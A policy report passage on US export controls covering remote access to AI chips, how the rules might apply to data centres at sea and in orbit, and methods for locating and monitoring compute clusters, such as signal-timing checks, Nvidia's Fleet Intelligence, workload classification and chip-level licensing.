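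**Changes after delivery.** A data centre that buys chips for a Japanese customer and rents them to ByteDance a year later needs a licence from BIS, which treats the switch as a "transfer (in-country)", its term for a change of use or user within a foreign country. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that American operators are not exempt. Suppliers must warn their buyers about the requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS decides applications case by case.

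**The 90-day deadline.** Data centres that were already supplying covered companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The main threat seems to be losing access to new American chips, which is much less serious for a company about to close than for one that has to replace its hardware every few years.

BIS also claims that some existing rentals were already illegal. Since October 2023 its regulations have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says that this requirement has always covered exports to a data centre where such a company uses more than 50% of the computing power, and advises violators to report themselves. If a Chinese company rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, the rental is below the new threshold but above 50%, so BIS would consider the original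 export illegal if the exporter knew of the arrangement. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deals "contestable", and most of the industry had read the law differently.

Under an exception, covered companies may rent any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system" if the exporter reports it to BIS. The system may only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. ByteDance could use rented chips to choose which videos people see, but not to generate videos. Compliance is hard to check because a company with 10,000 chips for recommendations could switch them to training at night without telling the provider.

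The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exemption for approved companies.

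BIS also warns that it will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion". It might restrict imports from them, require new licences for chips, lower their standing under US export controls, or blacklist companies there. It soon showed that it would blacklist companies when it put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List of restricted buyers on 23 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A small flag state that earns modest fees from registering floating data centres would have a lot to lose from a trade dispute with the United States, so this threat may be more useful at sea than the licence requirement.

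### How the rule might apply at sea and in orbit

The law firms' guides deal with data centres on land. This report infers what the rule means for ships and satellites from the general definitions in the export regulations, and BIS or a court could interpret the rule differently.

The regulations define an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, even if no other country receives it. If Panthalassa agreed to rent all six of its linked nodes to a company from Shenzhen and then towed them from Washington State to the high seas, it would probably need a licence before the nodes left American waters.

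The rules are harder to apply to a platform built abroad, because they define a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and the high seas are not a country. But a supplier must first send the chips to the shipyard. If it knew about the plan, it would need a licence at that point, because the rule covers data centres wherever they are. The rules leave a gap only if the owner finds a Chinese customer after the chips are aboard and the platform has left port. A "transfer (in-country)" must happen within a foreign country, so BIS would have to argue that a ship counts as part of its flag state. Some laws do extend to ships in this way, but usually explicitly.

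The gap is wider in orbit. Under the export regulations, launching a payload into space is not an export. Transferring a satellite's registration, control or ownership to someone in a D:5 country is an export, but renting out time on its chips transfers none of these. So an American company could apparently launch a data centre from Florida and rent all of it to Alibaba without a licence under section 744.24. For now the gap hardly matters, because Starcloud's satellite has one H100 and the threshold is 758. The government could also close it easily by attaching conditions to the other US licences the operator needs.

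### What the rule does not cover

A Chinese company can still rent chips inside the United States. The National Law Review points out that chips in an American data centre have never been exported, so section 744.24 doesn't apply to them. The abandoned proposal of January 2024 would have covered these rentals. American officials can easily inspect a data centre in Virginia, but they would need a reason to do so.

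The rule also doesn't cover customers from most of the world. A Swiss billionaire or a Gulf investment fund could rent 100,000 chips on a barge without a licence under section 744.24, provided the work wasn't for a covered company. BIS considers who the customer is and whom it works for, but not whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a permitted user can train a dangerous model without breaking the rule.

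Exporting a finished model's weights no longer requires a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, because BIS removed that requirement when it rescinded the rule. A permitted customer that trained a model for itself and only later decided to sell the weights to a Chinese company would be in an uncertain legal position.

Chips made without American help would be outside US export controls. BIS tries to keep this category small. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Even if BIS's position is legally sound, Huawei will not collect customer records for it.

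### Does BIS have the power to do this?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind US export controls, lets the government control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. Renting a chip over the internet does not necessarily move any of these. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (July 2026) described this as the reason companies could sell Chinese customers access to chips they could not ship to China.

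BIS used to take the view that cloud services were not exports. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, lists advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau said so. WilmerHale quotes its reasoning that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power.

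BIS now calls the new rule a "logical extension of existing controls". That description is most convincing when chips are sold. Export rules have long required licences for goods that will serve a forbidden purpose, and shipping a chip from California to Malaysia is clearly an export, whoever uses it afterwards. The description is less convincing when a data centre changes customers but the chips don't move. The 90-day deadline is the most doubtful part, because the chips may have arrived legally and still have the same use and user. WilmerHale observes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

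A court may not answer the question soon, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary judicial review. The first test in court could come when a company defends itself against a penalty. Until then, a data centre operator that openly disagrees with BIS risks losing its supply of chips.

Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*, which BIS supported. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control. According to Baker McKenzie, BIS could use this power where remote use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The U.S. House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it when WilmerHale described its status in November.

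Freshfields explains that the bill defines remote access as a foreign person using an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. This definition would suit ships and satellites much better than the present law, because it doesn't depend on the chip leaving the United States or being in a foreign country. It would seem to cover a chip in orbit, on the high seas or in Virginia. BIS would still have to write rules to use the power.

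The House and Senate versions differ on which services they cover. IAPS sorts cloud services into three kinds:

- **Infrastructure:** the customer rents machines and installs its own software.
- **Platform:** the provider manages the machines and offers tools, for instance to train a model on the customer's data.
- **Software:** the customer uses a finished program, such as a chatbot.

The Senate version covers only infrastructure. IAPS recommends adding platforms, since a company could otherwise train the same model on a managed service. That seems right, because the chips do the same work in both cases. The House version appears to cover software too, which could let BIS restrict access to AI models as well as chips.

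The Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. IAPS says it is unclear whether the letter covered people using the models over the internet, but Anthropic shut off access as if it did.

The AI Overwatch Act, which also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, may become law before this bill does. Party leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December. Congress had not yet voted on the final package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

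### The industry's objections

Lawyers for data centres and chip companies mostly object to the new rule's cost and vagueness. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as issues to raise in public comments, which close on 19 January 2027. Before the rule came out, Crowell & Moring noted that cloud companies had built their procedures over nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power was not an export. A provider with thousands of customers must now find out who owns them and whom they work for, and some customers will refuse to answer.

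The larger commercial objection is that restrictions will drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece against the AI Overwatch Act and two related bills, compares the bills with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Its author voted for that law as a congressman and now regrets it, because foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The article adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

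The satellite example is a fair warning about the long run. In the short run, a switch to Chinese chips depends on whether Chinese companies have enough good ones to sell abroad, and figures for shipments within China don't show that they do. The November rule also leaves most customers free to rent American chips. Those with the strongest reason to switch are Chinese companies, which were already under pressure to buy from Huawei, and the South-East Asian data centres that depend on them.

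### Laws that follow the developer or the market

A government can also regulate the company that trains or sells a model, wherever the chips are. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model on the EU market poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

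California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish information about the models they release and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with revenue of more than $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for the same large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

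Some members of Congress would go further with the AI Kill Switch Act, which has not left committee. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut down a system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train, at US cloud prices, and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

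These laws measure different things, so a 100-day run on BlueSea's 10,000 chips would be far above one threshold and below another:

| Law | What it measures | Threshold | BlueSea's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 744.24 | Chip power available to covered customers | 12,000,000 TPP | 158,000,000 TPP |
| EU AI Act | Compute used to train the model | 10²⁵ FLOP | Passes it after about 29 days |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Compute used to train the model | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
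| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Cost of training at US cloud prices | $100 million | About $70–80 million |

The last figure uses the November rental price for an equivalent number of B300s. Even above a threshold, Section 744.24 would apply only if the customer were from a covered country or working for a company from one, and the AI Act would apply only if someone put the model on the European market.

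OpenAI would have the same duties under EU and California law if it trained its next model on a ship. Laws based on who develops a model or where it is offered also cover developers that own their chips, which checks on rentals would miss.

These laws work best on companies with a business to lose. A private group that trained a model on a barge for its own use would have no European sales and perhaps no revenue. The AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, as well as models used only for military purposes. SB 53 does apply to frontier developers with little revenue, but California would first have to find out about the group and establish jurisdiction, and the training run might be over by then.

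Fixed compute thresholds also become less useful as training requires less compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were individually below California's threshold. Anthropic would still have duties as a company if it had trained any model above the threshold, but a new company that matched those models with less compute might have none.

### Renting in China and Europe

China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that provide network access and similar services to verify their users' real identities, and Chinese cloud companies ask for identity documents when somebody opens an account. These checks serve the government's general control of the internet and don't depend on the size of a training run. Like the AI Act, China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply based on where a service is offered, and they cover services offered to the public in mainland China.

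The United States has also tried to make Chinese buyers check their own customers. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for selling certain chips to China, including "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The condition has had little chance to work because, as Lau and colleagues report, none of the nearly 880,000 chips the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200s.

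The European Union has no general equivalent of section 744.24. It requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, which would include any with 758 H100s, to report their energy use, but not to say who their customers are.

The closest European rule is in the sanctions against Russia. Since October 2025, these have banned the supply of high-performance computing services, including access to AI chips, to the Russian government and companies established in Russia. The ban has no size threshold and treats computing power as a service, so nobody has to decide whether a chip has been exported. It also explicitly applies on board any ship under the jurisdiction of an EU country. A floating data centre with a Maltese flag therefore could not legally rent even one chip to a Russian company while on the high seas.

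## Tests of ways to find and monitor a cluster

The EU's ban on renting chips to Russian companies applies aboard a Maltese-flagged ship, but enforcing it requires someone to discover that the ship carries a cluster and that a Russian company is using it. These discoveries need different evidence. A satellite can locate a platform to within metres without revealing anything about its customers. A provider's logs can show a huge training job, but someone has to identify the provider before asking for them.

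### Seeing a cluster from outside

A large data centre on land is hard to miss because it needs a substation, rows of cooling units and usually planning permission. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company announcements to estimate the size of the world's largest sites. Most of their owners are happy for people to know about them, so this work provides little evidence of how often a search would miss a site that somebody had tried to hide.

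Heat and electricity use are harder to conceal than a building's purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres and that a site's power consumption roughly indicates how much computing it can do. But hidden sites remain a serious worry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that international nuclear inspectors concentrated on facilities Iraq had declared and failed to detect its secret weapons programme in the late 1980s.

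**At sea.** A platform in the open ocean has no other buildings around it. Large ships on international voyages must broadcast their identity and position by radio, and radar satellites can see ships that don't, even at night or through cloud. A long training run also gives observers many chances. If each daily satellite pass had only a 5% chance of picking out the platform, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 days would be

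1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

if the passes were independent. Recognising the vessel as a data centre is another matter, since a barge stacked with containers is an ordinary sight.

Infrared imaging is better for checking a suspicious vessel than for searching an ocean. BlueSea's generators would burn about 80,000 litres of diesel a day, which releases roughly 33 megawatts of heat, including the heat from the chips, but a big container ship under way gives off more. The cooling water would also be difficult to spot. If it carried away 14 megawatts and left the barge 4°C warmer than the sea, less than one cubic metre would flow out per second, and the waves would soon mix it in. However, a ship that runs its engines hard for months without going anywhere would attract attention.

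A platform is easier to find through its supplies and data links. Fuel tankers and crew boats have to come from somewhere, and a cable has to come ashore in some country. A satellite internet company needs to know roughly where a terminal is to aim a beam at it. SpaceX could therefore locate every Panthalassa node that uses Starlink, and the US government could ask SpaceX for those locations. But a link reveals a platform's position only while the link is in use.

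**In orbit.** Governments and amateurs already track satellites with radar and telescopes. A cluster of BlueSea's size would need about 42,000 square metres of solar panels, about 17 times the area on the International Space Station, which nobody could hide. Observers might not know whether a smaller satellite carried AI chips or communications equipment, but the area of its panels would limit how many chips it could power. Thirty square metres of panels supply about 10 kilowatts, enough for one server with eight H100s.

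### Following the chips

Monitors can also start from sales records, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. An auditor picks a sample of chips and follows the paperwork from the manufacturer through distributors and resellers to the final data centre. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and there are too many small resellers to follow every sale.

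They rate visits to data centres much higher, though visits are expensive and inspectors can be deceived. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Inspectors should therefore check both the serial numbers and that the equipment runs.

A cheaper idea is to ask for chips back. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If 5% of an owner's chips were missing, a request for 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The burden seems modest. A study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre found that technicians already replaced about 0.45% of them each year. (That is a twentieth of the failure rate in McCalip's cost model, so a remote cluster may need far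 fewer spares than the model implies.)

This method doesn't suit remote clusters. Retrieving a chip from a distant Panthalassa node could take more than a month, and retrieving one from a satellite would be impossible.

Insiders may be a better source of information than paperwork. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which still needed the House's approval. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected and require BIS to start investigating credible reports within 60 days. Any technician or sailor on a barge like BlueSea could claim the reward by reporting an owner who had broken export rules.

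### Timing a chip's answer

A government can also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, which proves which chip answered. The landmark measures how long this took. Since nothing travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways,

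greatest possible distance in km = 150 × delay in milliseconds

A chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, rarely take a straight route and are delayed by network equipment.

The test can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away, since a congested network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. Landmarks therefore have to be close to where chips are supposed to be. A chip in Johor, Malaysia, might reply to a landmark in Singapore within two milliseconds, which would put it within 300 kilometres of the landmark. Even a reply after 12 milliseconds would rule out mainland China.

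Several landmarks together can narrow down the location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes methods that compare the delays with past measurements to estimate the most likely location. These estimates are more precise than the speed-of-light limit, but unusual network conditions can make them inaccurate.

Published accuracy figures vary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, for a figure of about 20 miles at best. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, gives about 50 miles, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60. The figures are compatible if the first describes good conditions and the others typical ones. Any of these levels of accuracy would usually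 be enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

Location verification costs little. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald put the software at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5–12.5 million a year. Ansari, citing the same underlying research, gives a total of less than $1 million over several years, with only several dozen landmarks. Even $12.5 million a year is less than 2% of the value of the GB300s that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 alone.

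The method works much less well when the chip's answer comes through a satellite. With a satellite 550 kilometres up, the signal travels at least 1,100 kilometres in each direction, so the round trip would take more than seven milliseconds even if the chip were beside the landmark. If it took 30 milliseconds in practice, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, so a test from a landmark in Singapore could not rule out that it was in Beijing. With a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, the round trip would take nearly half a second and the chip could be anywhere on Earth.

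A satellite operator could narrow down a chip's location further by timing its reply aboard the satellite. Over a perfect link, the round trip to a chip directly below would take 3.7 milliseconds, which would show that the chip is within 550 kilometres of the satellite. But this would require the operator's cooperation and new software, whereas a landmark on land is an ordinary server.

A platform's movement during the test makes almost no difference, because a ship doing 20 knots travels only about 10 centimetres in 10 milliseconds. Movement between tests matters more. The same ship could cover nearly 900 kilometres in a day, although a Panthalassa node would cover only about 50. The verifier also has to know where the platform should be. On land, a registry can list an address for each chip, but a drifting node would need a permitted area, and a loose limit on distance could not show whether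 the node had moved from the high seas into a country's exclusive economic zone.

Tracking already locates a satellite far more precisely than signal delay could. Signal delay might still help to confirm that a particular chip was aboard, since the shortest possible delay to a ground station would fall as the satellite approached and rise as it moved away.

### Trials and Nvidia's own software

Engineers have built a rudimentary version of this test for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. In late 2025 Nvidia privately demonstrated its own version, which measured communication delays to Nvidia's servers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as an update that customers could choose to install.

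These trials weaken one of the main objections to chip tracking. Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking was not feasible at scale, and an industry group that includes Nvidia called it untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

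The data centre installs a program that reads information from the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and that it can use cryptography to check that Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips are authentic. BlueSea's H100s are Hopper chips, so the program could send their data to Nvidia but could not check their authenticity in this way.

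TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. That is a large trial, but even if each chip were three times as fast as an H100, they would make up only about 1.5% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents in existence. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, exactly how it will verify locations or what will happen to companies that refuse. It also has not published error rates, so the number of chips covered does not show how well the system catches smuggling.

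*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the requirement as applying to non-US companies that rent out chips. It would therefore not cover Panthalassa, which is American, or a private owner who kept a cluster for their own use.

Location checks also cannot locate a chip that is switched off, so the software would not have worked on the Megaspeed equipment that Nvidia said was in warehouses. An adversary who controlled a landmark, or the network between it and the chip, could falsify the measurements. The test depends on the chip's secret key, which someone with the chip in a laboratory might be able to extract.

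In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose solving the last problem by identifying each chip from small physical differences instead of a key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests. Telling millions of chips apart, after years of wear and at different temperatures, could be much harder.

Researchers at CSET conclude that signal timing and physical inspections are the two best methods, and that timing is the more cost-effective. CSET's *Export Controls* summarises their recommendation as a timing system supplemented by a small number of inspections. This combination makes sense on land, where an inspector can visit when a chip stops responding. On the high seas, the inspector would first need a boat and the flag state's permission.

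### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, and by November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Party leaders have since agreed to include it in the final package alongside the AI Overwatch Act, and Eastland reports that negotiators made minimal changes to it.

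The June version, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to write the final rules. Exporters might not have to use signal timing, because regular on-site inventories could be enough, or a statement from a reliable company that still had secure control of the chips. The text doesn't direct the department to require hardware changes, a "kill switch", or "geofencing", which disables a chip outside a permitted area. The department could waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage.

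June's wording is poorly suited to floating clusters. It covers chips exported, re-exported or transferred "to or within a foreign country", so, like the current export rules, it leaves unclear whether the high seas are covered. The mechanism also only has to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", such as China, so a chip on a barge in the mid-Pacific could pass regardless of what it was computing.

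### Telling training from other work

A provider can get clues to what a customer is doing by measuring power use and network traffic. In ordinary training, both rise and fall in step across thousands of chips for weeks. Chips that answer users' requests work in smaller groups, and demand changes with the time of day.

Power use alone is a poor guide to whether a cluster is training an AI model. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, according to Ansari, or 150 kilowatts on average. One of Panthalassa's planned 200-kilowatt nodes could supply that. A climate simulation may draw as much power as a large training run, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would fail to distinguish the two.

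Combining the clues works better. Ansari reports an experiment, from Heim and colleagues' work on cloud providers, in which programs learned to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the chips were. The programs used records from MIT's Supercloud, a research computing system, and were 95% accurate across ten model designs.

Even 95% accuracy can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, 100 of which are AI training, and the program classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about one alarm in six would be right. A provider could reduce the number of alarms by checking only customers with thousands of chips, but it would still have to investigate some alarms by other means.

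The users in the MIT data also had no reason to disguise their work. Ansari stresses that nobody has systematically tested the method against people who try to, and Scher and Thiergart expect classification from power use and similar signals to be difficult against a state. The test was also easier than a regulator's task, because it only involved recognising AI training, while a regulator would have to recognise a forbidden training run among many permitted ones.

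Newer training methods make training even harder to recognize. DiLoCo exchanges data only rarely, which makes its network traffic less distinctive, and generating attempts for reinforcement learning looks much like running a model for customers.

**Counting what is left over.** An inspector may not need to identify every job. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre declares its work and the inspector checks enough of it to show that too little computing time remains for a forbidden run. In 100 days, BlueSea's 10,000 chips would provide 24 million chip-hours. If an inspector could verify 23 million of them, the remaining million could hold at most

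1,000,000 × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit ones. Either is below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The hard part is verifying the 23 million. The inspector might repeat samples of the declared work, but would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes adding off-chip sensors, which would be harder for the operator to manipulate than its own records. According to the paper, hidden work could make the declared work appear to run too slowly or use too much power. Someone has to install the sensors, so this method is for data centres that have agreed to inspections.

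**Evidence in the finished model.** A published model can also reveal what type of chip it was trained on. Before training starts, software fills the model's weights with pseudorandom numbers, dividing the work among a chip's processing units. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains that Hopper chips have 132 of these units and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, which changes where each number ends up. Traces of the resulting pattern can survive training.

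In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue used these traces to identify Blackwell chips behind six models from four Chinese companies. He reproduced 445 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting weights exactly on a B300, but an H100 gave a different result. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*.

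This is stronger evidence than most estimates of smuggling, because anyone with the weights and the right chip can repeat the test. But the test doesn't show where the chip was or whether the developer used it legally. It also works only after a developer has published the weights, and a private group that trained a model on a barge for its own use would have no reason to publish them.

### Reporting and licensing built into chips

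Some researchers want the chip itself to keep the records. An H100 already has counters for its operations, memory traffic and power use, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying them. A secure version could sign its totals so that an inspector could add them up across a cluster.

A chip could also require a digitally signed licence, which would need replacing once the chip had used up an allowance or a date had passed. In one scheme Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip slows to 1% of its normal speed. Another, by Petrie, would put about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, any of which could stop essential circuits. Each block would use up to 40,000 transistors, so in total they would take up at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Space is therefore not the main obstacle, although Ansari thinks the blocks may be too small to include good protection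 against tampering.

Another design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys or permanently disables the chip. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

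Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms by readiness. The table gives the main ones.

| Readiness | What it means | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working prototypes or products exist | Providers' usage records; recognising training by cooperative customers; rough power monitoring; physical inspection |
| Near term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location by signal delay; chip registries; identity checks; recognising training despite attempts to disguise it |
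| Needs research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype | Secure counting of operations; proof of how somebody trained a model; FlexHEG; built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Training runs that need several parties' digital signatures; limits on connections built into chips |

This classification dates from April 2026, a month before Fleet Intelligence became generally available, so location by signal delay may now belong a row higher. Putting disguised training in the second row seems optimistic, given the lack of tests.

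The licensing designs would suit a remote cluster best, since a government could stop the chips without boarding anything, but they are also among the furthest from use. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into service. If chip makers started now, enough would be in service by mid-2032 at the earliest, and people could still use older chips without the mechanism.

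### How much depends on the operator

Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary. A company trying to avoid costs or paperwork would mostly look for weaknesses in software, many of which existing protections can handle. A well-funded private group could also attack the hardware. A state could take chips apart in a specialised laboratory, though doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. More seriously, a state might tamper with the design or the factory and compromise every chip at once.

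For this reason Ansari thinks hardware should be designed to show evidence of tampering rather than to be unbreakable. That standard is sensible where inspectors can later examine the chips, but it is much weaker for a barge they are not allowed to board or a satellite they cannot reach.

Cooperation matters even more for the methods that are ready today. A cloud company with thousands of customers wants to keep buying chips, so it has a reason to keep accurate records and install Nvidia's software. The owner of a private barge may be both provider and customer, in which case nobody else would hold the usage records, and a program trained on data from a willing university would have nothing to examine. Evidence from satellites, sales records and informants might still justify asking the flag state for an inspection, but it could not show what the chips were computing.

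*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about agreements between states. Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, it finds that governments could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances, although some would require major investment. These agreements are easier to verify because a state that has signed one can let inspectors in and install equipment for them.

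### Privacy and sovereignty

A system that can recognise a forbidden training run also collects information about permitted ones. Fleet Intelligence records how busy the chips are, their power draw and memory traffic, and the state of the links between them, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. The programs in the MIT experiment used much the same signals. A data centre that installs Fleet Intelligence to prove its location therefore also sends Nvidia clues about its customers' work. Nvidia has published the code so operators can check what the software collects, but they still have to trust Nvidia with the data.

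A location check, at least, could reveal much less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that measures its own distance from a landmark without identifying itself, then reports only that it is in a permitted area. To verify workloads, the chip could run in a protected mode that proves selected facts, such as the total amount of computing, while hiding the code and data. Ansari doubts that this mode is ready for a frontier training run, which needs the protection to cover thousands of chips together. An inspector must rely more on the hardware being secure when an operator reveals less information.

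Foreign governments also worry that whoever controls the software might use it against them. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. The CAIS Action Fund replies that signal timing gives nobody hidden access to a chip, and that the Chip Security Act does not require kill switches. This is a good answer about timing alone, but it is less reassuring about future licensing systems, which are meant to let somebody stop a chip.

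Mandatory tracking could also make American chips less attractive. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such controls would preserve or erode foreign trust in US technology. An operator at sea who wanted to avoid the United States might choose a Chinese chip without tracking, even if it were slower.

FlexHEG's designers suggest sharing control, so that certain training runs would need approval from all or most of a group of governments. The United States could not then disable another country's chips on its own. But if approval had to be unanimous, any one government could block everybody else's training runs. If a majority were enough, allies who held a majority could approve their own runs and refuse their rivals'.

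## Proposed controls and how they could be enforced

Governments can share control of chips only if the mechanism for doing so is built in, and no manufacturer sells such chips yet. Until one does, governments could refuse to supply a cluster, pressure the states and companies it depends on, or agree among themselves on rules, inspections and, as a last resort, force. Nobody has used these measures against a large cluster at sea or in orbit, so the arguments for them rely mostly on comparisons with nuclear material, weapons shipments and sanctions.

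### Refusing to supply chips

A supply ban could work because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90%. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the processors' circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the processors need. By comparison, every item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025).

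Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that followed an international agency's safety and security standards. Belfield argues that chip-making states would not tolerate an insecure "compute haven", analogous to a tax haven, because it would undermine their own security and regulation. The analogy also gives some reason for doubt, since tax havens have survived for decades while serving people and companies from the countries they undercut.

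The agreement also has a gap at sea, because a flag state can register a platform without importing a single chip. A ban would have to follow the chips to the cluster. It could build on Belfield's plans for tracking them:

1. The manufacturer gives every advanced chip a unique number and enters it in a registry.
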